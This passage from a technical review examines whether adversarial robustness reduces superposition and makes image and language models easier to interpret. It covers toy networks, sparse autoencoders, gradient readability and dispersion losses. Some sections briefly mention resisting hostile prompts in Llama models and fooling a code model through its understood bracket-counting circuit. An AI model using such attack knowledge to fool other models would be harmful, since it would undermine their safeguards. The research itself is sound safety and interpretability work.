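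They also counted active autoencoder features on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of ResNet18, a strong attack that adjusts the image in several steps raised the count from 126 to 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But attacked images also differ from the images the autoencoder was trained on, which could raise the count too.

Stevinson and colleagues instead examined the final layer of image classifiers, where each class has a known vector. If an attack makes the classifier label a truck as a car, the overlaps between class vectors predict which other classes' scores should rise or fall. In a ten-class vision transformer with only two dimensions before the final layer, the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. The attacks therefore follow the interference between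 class vectors when it is large, but these correlations don't measure how much more robust a classifier becomes without it.

Weight decay strengthened the same pattern. Increasing it from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions needed to cover 95% of the variance from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. In the toy network discussed earlier, weight decay reduced superposition by removing rare features. A ten-class classifier has to represent every class, so weight decay presumably packs them into fewer dimensions.

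### Losing features to gain robustness

Adversarial training may reduce superposition by making a network drop some of its features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* tested this in a toy network with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. At the two sparsest levels, a network trained ordinarily kept all 100.

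The chosen numbers made this outcome likely. The attacks had a length of roughly 1, a tenth of the average input's, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attack could change a weak feature by several times its maximum value, so storing it had little benefit. Real features probably don't divide so neatly into weak and strong.

If adversarial training does work this way in real models, it may make a network's features easier for people to describe but also leave it with fewer of them. The lost features might include ones that represent a rare disease or an unusual word.

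Superposition can also be fairly robust without being easy to interpret. Gorton and Lewis found that vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). ReLU removes the negative interference within each pair, but a single dimension still represents two unrelated features.

### Why robust image classifiers have readable gradients

The link between robustness and interpretability first attracted attention in vision. The gradient of a classifier's loss with respect to its input measures how strongly each pixel affects the loss and can be displayed as an image. For ordinary classifiers, these images often look like noise. Tsipras and colleagues were among the first to notice that they look more like recognisable objects after adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis report that Engstrom and colleagues also found neurons that correspond to concepts people understand.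 The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) adds that attacks on robust classifiers tend to produce visible characteristics of the wrong class.

A linear model shows why this can happen. In the earlier refusal example, the weights (3, 4) and (3, 0) gave the same score to the hidden state (1, 0), but training against an attacker favoured (3, 0). The gradient of a linear score is the weight vector, so changing the weights from (3, 4) to (3, 0) makes the gradient more like the input, raising their cosine similarity from 0.6 to 1. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021), another survey, describes a proof of a similar result for two-class linear classifiers. It also cites work showing that robust image classifiers rely less on texture and more on shape, as people tend to.

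Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, argue that the effect occurs because adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the set of realistic images. They also found a trade-off between test accuracy and how interpretable the gradients were.

*An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tests whether training a classifier to have interpretable gradients also makes it robust. The training loss includes one term that aligns the gradients with a chosen explanation and another that limits their size. The second term is itself a smoothness penalty, so it alone could account for any gain in robustness.

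A readable gradient shows which parts of an image matter, but not how the network combines them. It is therefore weaker evidence of interpretability than a circuit whose errors people can predict.

### Are single-concept features more robust?

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether features that each respond mainly to one concept are more robust. They trained one ResNet-18 on unlabelled images in the ordinary way and another with its output features forced to be non-negative, which makes them sparser. They also fitted a sparse autoencoder to the ordinary network. They then trained a linear classifier on each set of features, keeping the features fixed. The table gives each classifier's accuracy when the training labels were correct and when 90% of them were wrong.

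| Features | ImageNet-100, correct labels | ImageNet-100, 90% wrong | CIFAR-100, correct labels | CIFAR-100, 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 34.4 | 54.5 | 35.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2 | 45.9 | 54.4 | 39.1 |
| Non-negative training | 66.7 | 48.1 | 52.8 | 44.9 |

A model can learn from such labels because the wrong ones are spread over 99 classes, so the correct label is still about 11 times as common as any other. The single-concept features did slightly worse with correct labels and much better with wrong ones. They also did better on noisy images. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole image network with a non-negative constraint, accuracy rose by 3.9 points with a tenth of the labelled data and by up to 11.9 points with noisy labels.

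None of these tests included an attacker. Sparsity could also explain the gains, because a classifier with fewer active inputs may be less able to memorise wrong labels, whether or not each input has a clear meaning. Testing features that are equally sparse but mix several concepts would separate the two explanations. The task also favours features that score well as "single concept", because the score measures whether the images that activate a feature belong to the same class, and the task is to predict the class.

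Features that mix concepts can be better than single-concept features when the data are clean. Suppose the correct label depends on which of x_1 and x_2 is larger. The mixed feature x_1 − x_2 gives the answer whenever they differ, whereas x_1 alone often doesn't. Zhang and colleagues prove that x_1 separates the classes better once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong. However, they measure separation by dividing the distance between the class averages by the product of the two standard deviations. Halving a feature's values doubles this measure without changing the information in the feature, so the comparison depends on how the features are scaled. Random errors in fewer than half the labels leave the best cut-off for x_1 − x_2 at zero, so a classifier with enough data could still learn that cut-off.

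### What carries over to language models

For language models, Zhang and colleagues tested only fine-tuning. They modified LoRA, which trains small added matrices, by setting negative values to zero before, between and after those matrices. After they used this version to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on film-review sentiment, an automated safety grader gave the model's answers an average harm score of 3.5, compared with 7.9 for ordinary LoRA and 4.8 before fine-tuning. Task accuracy was also higher, at 94.8% compared with 92.8% for ordinary LoRA. When they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, the two methods had almost the same harm scores, at 6.0 and 6.1.

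The experiment tests whether safe behaviour survives fine-tuning, not whether the model resists hostile prompts. Between 37% and 46% of the intermediate activations in the added part of the model were zero, but the researchers did not check whether the rest corresponded to single concepts. Setting negative values to zero also restricts what the added matrices can do, so the method may have preserved safe behaviour just by limiting how much the model could change.

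The finding about gradients is harder to transfer from images to text because an image's gradient is itself an image, while a token's gradient is a list of thousands of numbers with no obvious visual form. Researchers usually reduce that list to an importance score for each word. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022) argues that ordinary adversarial training does not keep these scores consistent between the original text and an altered version. In one example, an attacker replaces "dull" with "pesky" in a negative film review. A classifier that gives the two words different importance relies on the word "cinema" instead and misclassifies the altered review. The paper proposes a method that also trains for consistent importance and reports better robustness under six kinds of attack. This suggests that stable explanations and stable answers can support each other in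 text classifiers, but ordinary adversarial training may not produce both.

Sheshadri and colleagues made Llama 3 much more resistant to hostile prompts with latent adversarial training, which attacks hidden states during training. They measured attack success and ordinary ability, so their results don't show whether the model became easier to interpret. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) addresses the question more directly by comparing language models with and without adversarial training. Its title indicates that simpler representations need not come with smaller circuits, and that whether they do depends on the chosen threshold.

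An interpretable language model can still have obvious weaknesses. In the weight-sparse code model, researchers understood the bracket-counting circuit well enough to fool the model with an unmatched bracket in a comment. Understanding the circuit did not remove the fault, but it could help developers decide what to fix.

### Spread-out tokens and separate features

A dispersion loss compares the hidden states of tokens, each of which is a sum of features. Suppose three features lie at right angles and two tokens have the hidden states (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.96 because they share a strong feature. Reducing that feature's activation from 5 to 0.5 in both tokens lowers the similarity to 0.2, but the interference between the features stays at zero because they are still at right angles.

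Spreading feature directions further apart on average doesn't necessarily remove interference either. Stevinson and colleagues compare two arrangements of three features in a plane. Both have v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0, 1), but v_3 is (0.71, 0.71) in A and (0.71, −0.71) in B. If each token activates one feature, the average cosine similarity between tokens with different features is 0.47 in A and 0 in B, so B is more dispersed.

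Suppose the model outputs the feature with the highest reading, and an attacker starts from an input that contains only feature 2. In A, the attacker has to shift the input by about 0.86 to make the model output feature 1, and by then the input contains more of feature 1 than of feature 2. In B, a shift of 0.5 is enough. Adding some of feature 3 raises the reading for feature 1 and lowers the one for feature 2, while feature 2 remains the largest part of the input. Dispersion has created this new way to fool the model, but it has also made it harder to get the model to confuse feature 2 with feature 3, which takes a shift of only 0.36 in A. Average similarity doesn't show which pairs of features interfere.

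The best argument for dispersion is that it might give features more room. If 100 features effectively share 10 dimensions, each feature's squared overlaps with the others must add up to at least 9 on average. With 20 dimensions, the minimum falls to 4. But a dispersion loss doesn't guarantee more dimensions, since pointing half the tokens in one direction and half in the opposite direction minimises the simpler version of the loss. A language model could also use any extra room to store more features, which might improve prediction but leave the features just as crowded.

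Neither Li and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested this in the models they trained with dispersion losses, and neither group compared probes, sparse-autoencoder features or circuits before and after adding the loss. Comparing sparse-autoencoder features would require several autoencoders for each model. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that sparse autoencoders learn different features even when they are trained on the same data. A difference between two autoencoders therefore need not reflect a difference between the models.
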